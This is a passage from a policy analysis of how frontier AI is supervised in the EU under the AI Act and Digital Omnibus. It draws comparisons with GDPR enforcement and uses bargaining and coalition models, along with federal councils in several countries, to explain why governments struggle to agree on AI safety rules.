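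The Act's wording supports both readings. Developers must deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which suggests that the Act covers testing. But these duties fall on providers, the companies that put a model on the European market, so a model that is never released may fall outside them. If the narrow reading is adopted, the Commission will have little power over the models that developers consider too dangerous to sell.

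The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, shifted more enforcement to the EU's AI Office. The office could already supervise a system if the same company had built both the system and its model, but the Act didn't explicitly exclude national authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* records that the office has had sole responsibility for these systems since 2 August. This responsibility now also covers systems built on a model from another company in the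 same group. The office also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

There are exceptions for areas with their own supervisors, so the same model can end up under several authorities.

| System built on the frontier model | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool made by an unrelated company | National authority |
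| A feature of a very large social network | AI Office |
| A safety component of an electricity grid, even if the developer made it | National authority |
| A bank's tool for deciding who gets a loan | National financial supervisor |

The Act sets deadlines for cooperation between the two levels. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months, which is a long time in frontier AI. The answer can be a refusal with reasons. If a national authority can't finish its own investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, the office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

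The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the official text on EUR-Lex include late technical standards and delays in creating national authorities. The central supervisor was therefore more or less ready before many of the national ones.

### How developers and officials wrote the Code of Practice

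The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill this gap until European standards bodies finish their work, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

The AI Office opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with about 1,000 participants, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical precautions, and developers' internal governance. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how independent chairs, chosen partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome, wrote the text and revised it after each round of comments. Model developers also had their own workshop. The drafters missed the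 Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final Code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the few developers whose models pose a systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) had 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, xAI.

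| What they signed | Developers |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others |

Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter.

Signing the Code has modest legal benefits. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU, and it states that following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. It also reduced the Board's role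 from judging the Code's adequacy jointly with the AI Office to giving an opinion that the Commission must take into account.

### A common standard or a way of sorting themselves?

If developers had sorted themselves by strictness, those least willing to take precautions should have refused the safety chapter. Meta fits this pattern, but xAI accepted the safety chapter and no other. Nearly all the leading American developers now follow the same safety procedures, at least on paper. Developers can't escape the law by refusing to sign, so the Code is much less open to forum shopping than a market where they can switch regulators. The Brussels effect may spread some of these procedures beyond Europe.

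But the Code standardizes developers' procedures much more than their risk limits. Signatories promise to assess particular risks, bring in outside evaluators in most cases and report a serious security breach within five days. Each still writes its own safety framework and sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. California's law has the same weakness, though the Commission can question whether a framework is good enough, while California is mostly limited to checking whether the developer followed it. A signatory can also leave the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

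The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to work out how to apply the Code consistently, although EU competition law still limits what rivals can agree there. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer change its safety approach when competitors release increasingly capable models that may be unsafe. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

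Such a clause could support cooperation. In the developers' game, B gets 4 by racing while A is careful. If A will start racing as soon as B does, B gets only 2 by racing and does better by staying careful and getting 3. But if a developer outside the Code releases a less careful model, it could trigger every signatory's clause at once, and B would then gain nothing by holding back. The least careful competitor would in effect set the standard for everyone. Whether the clause helps therefore depends largely on how narrowly the AI Office defines "exceptional", and on whether it can make Meta and the Chinese developers meet the Act's requirements without the Code.

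### What happened when data protection had no central regulator

The EU has tried a more divided system for privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 with the same basic rules in every member state, but national authorities enforce it. When a company handles personal data across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.

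For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Most of these companies picked Ireland years before the GDPR for its low corporate tax and English-speaking workforce, so their presence there is poor evidence that they chose it for a lenient privacy regulator. But the lead-authority rule gave a country with about 1% of the EU's population the first say over services used across the EU. Ireland also depends heavily on these companies for jobs and tax revenue, which puts its regulator in much the same position as the American state bank examiners.

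The rule has already affected OpenAI. In March 2023, when the company had no European establishment, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. OpenAI then made its Dublin subsidiary responsible for European users' data from February 2024, and Ireland has led new cross-border cases since.

Other authorities have four weeks to object to a draft decision. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time. Its decision binds the lead authority. No single country can block the decision, so the procedure avoids the joint-decision trap, in which every government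 has a veto.

### The WhatsApp dispute

In December 2018 the Irish regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp had clearly told people what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight objected, and the regulator couldn't settle the matter with them, so it referred it to the Board in June 2021.

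The Board took about eight weeks to decide. It found further breaches, told Ireland to take account of the whole Facebook group's turnover, and rejected Ireland's practice of counting only the most serious of several related breaches when setting the fine. In September 2021, almost 33 months after the case began, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

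The other authorities corrected the fine but could do little about the delay, because most of it came before they had a draft to object to. A lead authority that wanted to protect a company could do more for it by working slowly than by proposing a small fine. There is no proof that Ireland did this, but the system made it hard for critics to find out.

### In defence of the Irish regulator

Helen Dixon, who ran the Irish regulator until 2024, argued that her critics underestimated the work of applying a new law to some of the world's richest companies under Irish rules on fair procedure. A rushed decision might not survive an appeal. The Board did not always side with her counterparts either. In its first dispute, over a data breach at Twitter, it rejected their requests to find additional infringements and required only a larger fine.

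Ireland's record also looks much better than it did in 2021. By mid-2025 its GDPR fines came to more than €4 billion, the most of any national authority. That total somewhat overstates Ireland's own strictness, because the Board had forced up several of the largest fines. Ireland had proposed no fine in the case that led to the biggest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023. But it had proposed ordering Meta to suspend its transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, which might have hurt the company more than a fine.

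The workload probably explains much of the delay. A bigger budget would help with that, but it would not remove the conflict of interest.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that keeps the lead-authority rule but aims to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027 a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in the most complex cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree before it puts years of work into a draft. The WhatsApp draft took about 24 months, which would have missed the normal deadline but met the extended one.

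### What central supervision avoids

A frontier developer gains nothing under the AI Act by putting its representative in a lenient country, because the Commission supervises its models wherever the representative is. A government that depends on one developer's taxes also cannot slow down an inquiry by controlling the first draft of the decision. The Commission has an economic interest in attracting AI investment to Europe, but it is responsible for the whole EU, so it has more reason than a national government to consider harm in all 27 countries.

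Centralisation also removes a check on lenient enforcement. Eight authorities were able to challenge Ireland's draft fine as too low and force a vote on it. If the AI Office is too lenient with a model, the AI Board can complain, but it has no vote that binds the Commission. Like the federal bank examiners, the office may well be stricter than a local regulator would be, but no other body has the power under the Act to examine the same models and reveal where the office has been too lenient.

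### What remains exposed to national differences

National differences still matter for systems, because countries' authorities will have different budgets and expertise, and countries write their own penalty rules within the Act's limits. The Act handles disagreements better than the GDPR. If one country restricts a dangerous system and another objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the first country's notification whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every country must take similar action. One strict authority can therefore protect the whole EU without waiting for a lead authority, although the six-month period starts only after an authority has investigated and acted.

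Some frontier risks will also be only partly visible to each level. A model may look safe when the AI Office tests it alone and become dangerous once another company connects it to a laboratory or a power grid. The national authority would know about the product and the AI Office about the model, so they would have to share information quickly. Developers also have some influence over who supervises them, because the AI Office usually supervises products they sell themselves, while a national authority usually supervises products that unrelated customers build on their models. Developers probably choose between these arrangements for commercial reasons. Where a model processes personal data, the GDPR applies as well, so OpenAI answers to the AI Office for the safety of its models and to Ireland's Data Protection Commission for their use of Europeans' data.

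## Why governments fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all

When EU countries disagree about a dangerous AI system, the Commission can often settle the matter. Nobody can settle such disagreements between the United States, the EU and China, and Congress hasn't settled them for the American states, so these governments have to bargain with each other. Economists have a famous argument that such bargaining should produce good rules, and several results that help explain why it often doesn't.

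### The case for bargaining

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the two can bargain freely, they will choose the herd size that maximises their combined income. The law determines who pays whom, but not the size of the herd. This became known as the Coase theorem. A common modern version assumes that the parties have clear, enforceable rights and full information, and that negotiating costs nothing. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) calls it one of the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics, and develops a logically sound version because people have stated it so loosely.

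Governments could trade in the same way. In the earlier example, the small state that hosts a developer chooses a strictness of 0.91, but 5 would be best for everyone combined. Moving to 5 would leave the state about 92 worse off and people elsewhere about 259 better off. If other governments paid the state 150, it would gain about 58 overall and they would gain about 109. On this view, a spillover alone can't explain a bad rule, because other governments should have paid for a better one.

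The money goes to the state that creates the danger, which many people would find unfair. Paying that state also gives others a reason to relax their rules and then demand payment for tightening them. But Gillette argues in *Regionalization and Interlocal Bargains* that neighbouring local governments, like firms in long-term contracts, depend on each other enough to have strong incentives to cooperate.

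### Three kinds of federalism

In *Rethinking Federalism*, Inman and Rubinfeld (1997) distinguish three ways to organise a federation. Economic federalism lets communities compete to provide local services and makes a strong central government responsible for shared goods and cross-border problems. Cooperative federalism relies on agreements between the communities, typically through a council in which each has a veto or something close to one. Democratic federalism leaves these decisions to an elected legislature that votes by majority.

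The council's main attraction is that it protects minorities, since a small state can refuse a rule that would ruin it. Its weakness is inefficiency. In an earlier paper, *A Federalist Fiscal Constitution for an Imperfect World* (1988), Inman and Rubinfeld argued that Coase's promise of efficient bargaining fails without full information and perfect contracts. A majority vote doesn't need everyone's consent, but the majority can then push costs onto the states it outvotes. Inman and Rubinfeld accept that efficiency will sometimes conflict with political participation and the protection of rights, so a federation often has to compromise.

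Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for the United States depend on democratic federalism, because Congress would write the main rules. The network that Kerry and colleagues favour is closer to cooperative federalism. Even economic federalism, the most favourable of the three to competition, would not leave frontier safety to competing states, because so much of the harm crosses borders. But economic federalism assumes a central government, which the world doesn't have, so only cooperative federalism is available between countries for now.

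### What each government gets without a deal

A party's outside option is what it gets if negotiations fail, and it won't accept less than that. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives a formula for how two parties might divide the gains from a deal.

Suppose a joint testing programme would be worth 10 to two governments together. Without a deal, the first would get 2 and the second 4 (their outside options), so the deal adds 4 in total. Nash's solution divides the 10 so that the product of their gains is as large as possible. If the first government receives *x*, that product is (*x* − 2)(10 − *x* − 4). It reaches its maximum of 4 when *x* is 4, and is only 3 when *x* is 3 or 5. The first government therefore gets 4 and the second gets 6, each 2 more than without a deal.

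Nash derived this formula from four conditions: no other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off, parties in identical positions get the same payoff, changing the units in which a party measures its payoff doesn't affect the result, and neither does removing an option the parties wouldn't have agreed on. The formula describes a reasonable bargain but doesn't guarantee that real governments will reach it.

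Now suppose a developer in a third country offers to move to the second government's territory if that government stays out of the programme.

| Second government's outside option | Value the deal creates | First government gets | Second government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | None | 2, without a deal | 9, without a deal |

If the offer raises the second government's outside option to 9, the two governments together need at least 11, but the programme is worth only 10. A smaller offer leaves the deal possible but shifts most of its value to the second government. The developer doesn't have to move for this to happen, as long as the government believes it would.

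It matters where the developer comes from. If it would leave the first government's territory, the first government might lose the 5 that the second gains. Their outside options would then be −3 and 9, which still add up to 6, so a deal would still create 4. The first government would end up with −1 and the second with 11. In effect, the first would compensate the second for not taking its developer. Competition for a developer within the group therefore redistributes the gains from a deal, while an offer from outside can eliminate them. One solution is to bring the third country into the talks, but a larger group has its own problems.

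### When neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other

Nash assumed that each party knows what is at stake for the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) dropped that assumption in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* and proved that some worthwhile deals will then fail.

Suppose one government wants to pay another to adopt a safety rule. The rule's value to the first government and its cost to the second are each equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and each government knows only its own amount. The deal is worthwhile when the value exceeds the cost, which happens half the time. But the first government has a reason to understate the value so that it pays less, and the second has a reason to overstate the cost so that it is paid more. When the value is only slightly above the cost, these misstatements prevent the deal.

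The theorem shows that no negotiating procedure can fully solve this if each government can refuse to take part once it knows its own figure, each reports whatever suits it best, and no outsider adds money. In this example, even the best procedure produces a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least a quarter, which happens about 28% of the time instead of 50%. The governments still get about 84% of the possible gains, because the deals they lose are the least valuable ones.

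The result also requires that the governments be unsure whether the deal is worthwhile. If both knew that the rule was worth at least 0.6 and cost at most 0.5, they could fix the price at 0.55 and always agree. Private information should therefore be a small obstacle to cheap precautions against obvious dangers, such as securing models against theft. It is a bigger obstacle to delaying a release by six months. The government that hosts the developer would have to estimate the cost of the delay, probably with the developer's help, and both that government and the developer would gain by exaggerating it.

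### The temptation to stay out

In Coase's example, the rancher and the farmer are already negotiating. Dixit and Olson (1997) point out in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that each party to a truly voluntary agreement must first decide whether to take part. In their model, only those who choose to join then bargain, and the bargaining itself works perfectly, as Coase assumed.

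Suppose ten governments could set up a centre to monitor dangerous AI. It would cost 7 and be worth 3 to each of them, including any that didn't pay. If enough governments join to make the centre worthwhile for those that join, they split the cost equally. Otherwise, the centre isn't set up. Two governments would gain only 6 from a centre that costs 7, so at least three must join.

One stable outcome is that exactly three governments fund the centre. Each pays 2.33 for a benefit worth 3, and none of them will leave, because the centre would then collapse. The other seven get the benefit free. Every government would prefer to be one of those seven, and the model doesn't determine which three pay.

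If the governments can't coordinate and each joins with the same probability, that probability settles at about 12%, where a government does equally well by joining or staying out. Three or more then join only about 11% of the time, so the centre usually doesn't exist, although it would be worth 30 in total and cost 7. With four governments instead of ten, that chance would be about 36%. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, likewise summarises Dixit and Olson's general result as showing that the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the number of parties grows.

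In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but very small transaction costs were enough to disrupt the efficient one. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports a laboratory test of the model, in which the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted. This is only mildly reassuring, because the participants were not governments answering to voters and developers.

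### Why stable coalitions are often small

Precaution comes in degrees, unlike the monitoring centre, which either exists or doesn't. A government that leaves an agreement can also keep benefiting from the precautions the remaining members take. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines how many countries would stay in a treaty if nobody could force them to. Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

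A simple version of this kind of model has ten identical countries, each choosing how much precaution to require. Each unit of precaution is worth 1 to every country, and a country that requires *q* units loses *q*²/2. A country acting alone chooses 1 unit, because it ignores the benefit to the other nine. In a coalition of *k* countries, each member counts the benefit to all *k*, so it chooses *k* units.

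| Coalition size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

Ten countries would each get a payoff of 50 if they all cooperated fully, but no coalition larger than three can hold together. A member of a coalition of four gets 14. If it leaves, the other three carry on with less precaution and it gets 15.5 as an outsider, so it leaves. A member of a coalition of three gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so it has no reason to leave. The limit would still be three with a hundred countries. With ten, a coalition of three achieves only about 12% of the possible improvement.

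The remaining members can't punish a country that leaves very much, because they relax their own rules only as far as suits them. Barrett found that larger coalitions are possible under different assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve separately. Many countries stay if they would take most of the worthwhile precautions anyway, because they gain little by leaving, but they gain much more by leaving a treaty that requires far more than they would do alone. The number of countries that sign an AI agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes what they do.

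Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, notes that theories of such agreements predict fairly little cooperation, or even none. He examines what happens when the parties also care about each other's payoffs, which might lead them to cooperate more.

The model's ten countries are identical, so a coalition of three leaves most of the danger outside it. Frontier AI developers, however, are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China, so an agreement between two or three governments could cover nearly all of them. In the model, safety also depends on the total of all countries' precautions. If the danger from frontier AI instead depends mostly on the least careful country, a country that leaves the agreement exposes itself as well as the others, so it has less to gain by free riding. But a single country that refuses to join can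 then undo the others' precautions.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Governments that all want a deal may still doubt that the others will keep it. American states can partly solve this problem with an interstate compact, an agreement that each state enacts as law. In 1987 the Supreme Court described a compact as "after all, a contract", and courts can make a state comply. The National Center for Interstate Compacts counted about 200 compacts in 2010. Huq argues in *Does the logic of collective action explain federalism doctrine?* that states can often solve collective problems without national coercion, citing compacts and other kinds of cooperation, including a nine-state scheme for trading emissions permits.

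California, New York and Illinois could in principle set common AI safety rules through an interstate compact, although they might need Congress's consent. A compact can also benefit its members while harming others. Six New England states once used one to keep milk prices high, which helped dairy farmers at the expense of consumers.

Countries have no court with comparable power over them, so they rely mostly on the threat of retaliation. Suppose two governments play the developers' game every year. Each either enforces a safety rule or secretly doesn't, and both stop enforcing it for good once a breach is discovered. A government that cheats gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Cheating is worthwhile only if the government values a payoff next year at less than half of the same payoff this year.

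If a breach takes two years to discover, the government that cheats gains for two years before it starts to lose. For the agreement to hold, each government must then value next year's payoff at least about 71% as much as this year's, or about 79% if discovery takes three years. These percentages also reflect the chance that the relationship will continue. The agreement is weakest when governments expect one country to gain a decisive lead in AI soon, because they will then care less about later retaliation.

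### The joint-decision trap

An agreement can also last too long. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, asked why governments in West Germany and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, kept policies that nearly everyone thought were bad. He pointed to two conditions: central decisions needed the direct consent of the member governments, and that consent had to be unanimous or nearly so.

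Farm policy was his main European example. In the 1960s France wanted to sell its produce across the Community, while West Germany wanted to keep prices high for its own farmers. They agreed on an open market with prices close to German levels. This encouraged farmers to produce far more than people would buy at those prices, and the Community paid for the surplus. By 1984 the policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), or 65% of the Community's spending. Many small farmers still didn't have an adequate income.

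Unanimity seems safe when governments first make an agreement, because any government that would lose by it can refuse, and without an agreement each stays free to act alone. Once they have a common policy, it stays in place until they all agree to change it, so a single government that still benefits can block any change, however badly the policy fits new circumstances. The members may also have given up the power to act alone, in which case they can't adopt their own policies instead.

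An AI agreement could easily go the same way. Suppose three governments agree to test every model trained with computing power above a certain threshold, and the rule is worth 3 to each of them. Training methods then improve, so developers can build dangerous models below the threshold, and many of those developers are in the third country. The old rule is now worth 1 to each of the first two governments and still 3 to the third. A lower threshold would be worth 4, 4 and 2. It would double the total from 5 to 10, but the third government would veto it.

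There are several ways out:

- **Side payments:** the first two governments each gain 3, so they can easily afford to compensate the third for its loss of 1.
- **Package deals:** they can give way on something else that the third government wants, such as access to computer chips.
- **A different default:** if the old rule expires and nobody gets anything without a new one, the third government will accept 2.
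- **Threats to leave:** if the others can credibly threaten to abandon the agreement, the third faces the same choice.
- **Central action:** if a higher authority would otherwise impose a rule worth only 1 to the third government, it will also accept 2.

Scharpf observed package deals and side payments throughout European bargaining, and thought unanimity worked better when somebody could fall back on a majority vote or a central decision. Threats to leave sometimes worked too. In 1984, even modest reforms required the threat of British withdrawal and the near-bankruptcy of the farm policy. Adrienne Héritier's *Policy-Making and Diversity in Europe* (1999) later described more informal ways out of deadlock, including vague commitments that let governments agree first and settle the details afterwards.

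Compensation doesn't always work. A government may object to losing control, which is hard to compensate for. It may know exactly what it would lose from a change while the benefits are uncertain and spread across many countries, as with slowing down frontier AI. Or all the governments may have to lose something, and each may negotiate mainly to push its loss onto the others. Scharpf thought governments did better when they settled how to share losses fairly separately from the question of which policy would work. This requires trust and is easier when there are growing benefits to share.

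The governments' own institutional interests make the trap harder to escape. Scharpf found that even governments reluctant to integrate further would rather accept policies they disliked than give up a veto, because a bad policy harms a government once, while losing the veto weakens it in every later negotiation. The arrangement can therefore suit everyone with the power to change it, even though it keeps producing poor results.

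Scharpf probably underestimated how far Europe could change. He doubted that formally allowing more majority votes would make much difference, because governments would still protect each other's vetoes. But EU governments adopted the AI Act under a procedure that gave no single country a veto, and they amended it less than two years after it came into force. *Fritz W. Scharpf, “The Joint-Decision Trap”*, a later handbook chapter on the idea, concludes that it offers important insights into European decision-making but by no means explains all of it. Scharpf excluded one-off deals and groups that members can easily leave from his argument. A loose network of AI safety institutes is therefore unlikely to fall into the trap, while a treaty organisation with binding rules and a council that must decide unanimously easily could.

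### Matching remedies to obstacles

| Obstacle | What helps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's offer improves one government's outside option | Payments from the other governments, or including the developer's home country | Governments may seek out such offers to get a better deal |
| Private information | Independent measurement, or agreeing on a procedure before anyone knows who will bear the cost | Developers hold much of the evidence |
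| Staying out | A minimum number of members, or benefits that only members receive | Members may prefer to go ahead without the holdouts |
| Members gain by leaving | Trade restrictions on non-members | Non-members may retaliate |
| Unenforceable promises | Courts, or quick detection and retaliation | Countries guard their secrets |
| Vetoes that protect old rules | Package deals, side payments, expiry dates, majority votes or the threat of central action | Governments want to keep their vetoes |

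Requiring a minimum number of members prevents free riding only if the governments that join would really abandon the project when the minimum isn't met. The contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for developers uses such a rule. If the monitoring centre needed all ten governments, each would pay 0.7 for something worth 3, and none could get it free. But if only nine joined, each would still gain 2.22 by going ahead, and the tenth, knowing this, could still free ride.

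Restricting the benefits to members is more credible, because members don't have to hurt themselves to do it. They could share test results or advanced chips only with each other, although outsiders would still benefit if the agreement prevented a catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave them a reason to join besides protecting the ozone layer.

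Some remedies make other obstacles worse. Side payments reward governments for exaggerating their costs, so they work best when an independent body can check the figures. Requiring more governments to join reduces free riding but gives more of them a veto. An expiry date makes an outdated rule easier to replace but gives every government a regular opportunity to abandon its promises. It might be better to let technical details such as computing thresholds expire while keeping the duty to test permanent.

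A central authority with the power to compel governments could overcome most of the obstacles. It could make them all take part, enforce their promises and override a veto, though it would still have to find out what its rules cost and how much danger they removed. Sometimes the threat of using that power is enough. For example, Congress could tell the American states that it will impose a national rule unless they agree on common safety rules by a certain date. But the states would have to believe that Congress could pass such a rule, and so far Congress has given them little reason to believe that.

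## How federations negotiate common rules

Federations have long had to bargain over common rules, and many now do so through intergovernmental councils rather than relying on occasional meetings. These councils are standing bodies in which ministers or heads of government negotiate common policy. Some include the national government, while others include only the states. Council members face the same obstacles to agreement as any other group of governments, but a well-designed council can reduce several of them.

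### What a standing council adds

A government that breaks a promise made in a council meets the same colleagues again within months, whereas after a one-off summit it may never have to explain itself. Hegele and Behnke (2017) interviewed 13 senior civil servants about three German councils for *Horizontal coordination in cooperative federalism*. They report that when a German state wants to deviate from common environmental policy, the others sometimes remind it of the unanimous resolutions it voted for.

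Staff and working groups do much of the bargaining between meetings. They compare drafts and settle technical points so ministers can spend time on the real disagreements. They also gather information about what each government plans and what has worked elsewhere. Gathering this information only partly solves the problem of private information, because each government still supplies its own estimate of what a rule would cost it.

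Voting rules, too, affect how easily members can agree on common rules. In 2004 the conference of German state premiers began allowing decisions with the support of 13 of its 16 members. If each premier independently has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, all 16 will support it only about 19% of the time, but at least 13 will do so about 93% of the time. But outvoted states may ignore the resolutions, which aren't legally binding.

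A standing agenda also lets governments link issues. Suppose one proposal would benefit state A by 5 units and harm state B by 2, while another would do the reverse. If both states have a veto, each proposal would fail on its own, but adopting both would leave each state 3 units better off. Heads of government can make such trades across all policy areas, while a council of environment ministers has fewer issues to trade.

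*The purpose of intergovernmental councils* (Behnke and Mueller, 2017), which introduces studies of seven countries, gives reasons for states to take part in councils even though each could leave the work to the others. Members quickly get information and influence, while a state that stays away avoids little work and loses its say. This explains why governments attend, but not why they would agree to anything burdensome once they are there.

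### The formal rules in five federations

| Arrangement | Who sits | How it decides | Do decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Bundesrat | Members of the 16 state governments | Majority of 69 votes, with three to six per state | Yes, as part of the national legislature |
| German ministerial conferences | State ministers or premiers, often with a federal guest | Usually unanimity, sometimes 13 of 16 | Only politically |
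| Swiss Conference of Cantonal Governments | 26 cantonal governments | 18 votes for a common position | Only politically |
| Swiss intercantonal treaties | Cantons that join | Each canton ratifies | Legally, on members |
| Canadian first ministers' meetings | Prime minister and 13 premiers | Consensus | Only politically |
| Australian National Cabinet | Prime minister and eight state and territory leaders | Consensus | Only politically |
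| US interstate compacts | States that join | Each legislature passes the same text | Legally, on members |

### Germany

The German states take part in national lawmaking through the Bundesrat, the second chamber of parliament. Each state must cast all its votes the same way. If the parties in its coalition government can't agree, it abstains, which has the same effect as voting no because a measure needs a majority of all 69 votes.

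In the early 2000s, more than half of federal laws needed the Bundesrat's consent. The states carry out most federal laws, and if a law told their officials how to do so, the Bundesrat could veto the whole law, including parts that had nothing to do with administration. An opposition party that governed enough states could therefore block much of the national government's programme.

A constitutional reform in 2006 let the federal parliament regulate administrative procedures without consent, as long as the states could adopt different procedures. The states lost some vetoes and in return got sole power over subjects such as prisons and shop opening hours. Package deals like this can get governments out of the joint-decision trap. The share of laws needing consent fell to almost 40%. But Hegele and Behnke note that the two levels kept coordinating closely, and that ten years later joint decisions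 were widely accepted as necessary.

Much of this coordination happens in the premiers' conference and in 18 ministerial conferences, each covering one policy area. The states use them mainly to share information and to carry out laws in similar ways. They have less need to use the conferences to oppose the federal government, because they can do that in the Bundesrat. A state can also try out an idea for a federal law in a conference before risking a public defeat in the Bundesrat. Ministers from the same party meet beforehand to agree on a position, but party loyalty rarely prevents a compromise, since many different coalitions govern the states.

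One of the hardest bargains between Germany's federal and state governments was the "debt brake" of 2009, which put limits on government borrowing into the constitution. They worked out the reform in a joint commission, and the Bundesrat approved it. From 2020 the states could borrow only in downturns and emergencies. As a side payment, five of the weaker states received a total of €800 million a year until 2019 to help them prepare.

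Schnabel (2019), in *Intergovernmental Councils and the Stability of Federal Systems*, counts Germany's debt brake as a success, though with some signs that the governments settled for the least they could all accept. By 2019, every state except Saarland had written the limits into its own law. In 2025, two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament relaxed the brake to let the states together borrow up to 0.35% of national income a year.

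### Switzerland

Voters elect the members of Switzerland's upper house and the cantons can't instruct them, so cantonal governments have no equivalent of Germany's Bundesrat. In 1993 the cantons founded the Conference of Cantonal Governments to represent them in national politics. Cantons that disagree with a common position can still say so publicly.

Councils for particular subjects handle most technical coordination, and the cantons can make the results binding by treaty. The usual weakness of such treaties is that a canton can refuse to join. Since 2008 the federal parliament has been able, at other cantons' request, to compel holdouts to take part in treaties in certain fields, such as waste disposal and specialist medicine. This limits free riding without giving the federal government authority over those fields.

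In 2007 the Swiss cantons' education ministers agreed on a treaty, HarmoS, to harmonise compulsory schooling, including the starting age and the length of each stage. Fifteen cantons joined, while voters in seven rejected it. Some cantons that stayed out adopted much of its content anyway.

Schnabel is right to credit the education ministers' conference with harmonising schools without federal interference, but the Swiss cantons were negotiating under a credible threat of it. The year before the treaty, voters had approved a constitutional article that requires the federal government to step in if the cantons fail to harmonise.

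### Canada

Canada's first ministers' meetings have no fixed schedule. The prime minister decides when to meet the premiers, and their agreements are hard to enforce. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the federal parliament could, without the provinces' consent, limit payments promised to them under a cost-sharing agreement.

In the late 1990s Canada's provinces wanted to restrict the federal spending power, which Ottawa used to shape policy in provincial areas by funding programs there. They tried to agree on a common position at their own annual conference, but that body was weak. The few joint meetings with Ottawa were also weak and mostly served to get the provinces' approval for federal proposals.

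The result was the Social Union Framework Agreement of 1999, which accepted the spending power. Ottawa promised to get most provinces' consent before starting new national programmes with shared costs. Quebec refused to sign, and Schnabel finds that the federal government later failed to keep to the agreement. In 2003 the premiers set up the Council of the Federation, which excludes the prime minister and often calls for more federal money.

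### Australia

From 1992, Australia's governments negotiated mainly through the Council of Australian Governments (COAG). The prime minister chaired it and the federal government ran its secretariat. In 2008, COAG agreed to merge more than 90 separate federal grants into a handful with fewer conditions.

Australia's federal government designed most of this reform, but it circulated drafts through committees and working groups, and the states got some of what they wanted. It helped that the same party governed everywhere when the talks began. According to Schnabel, the federal government later broke parts of this agreement too.

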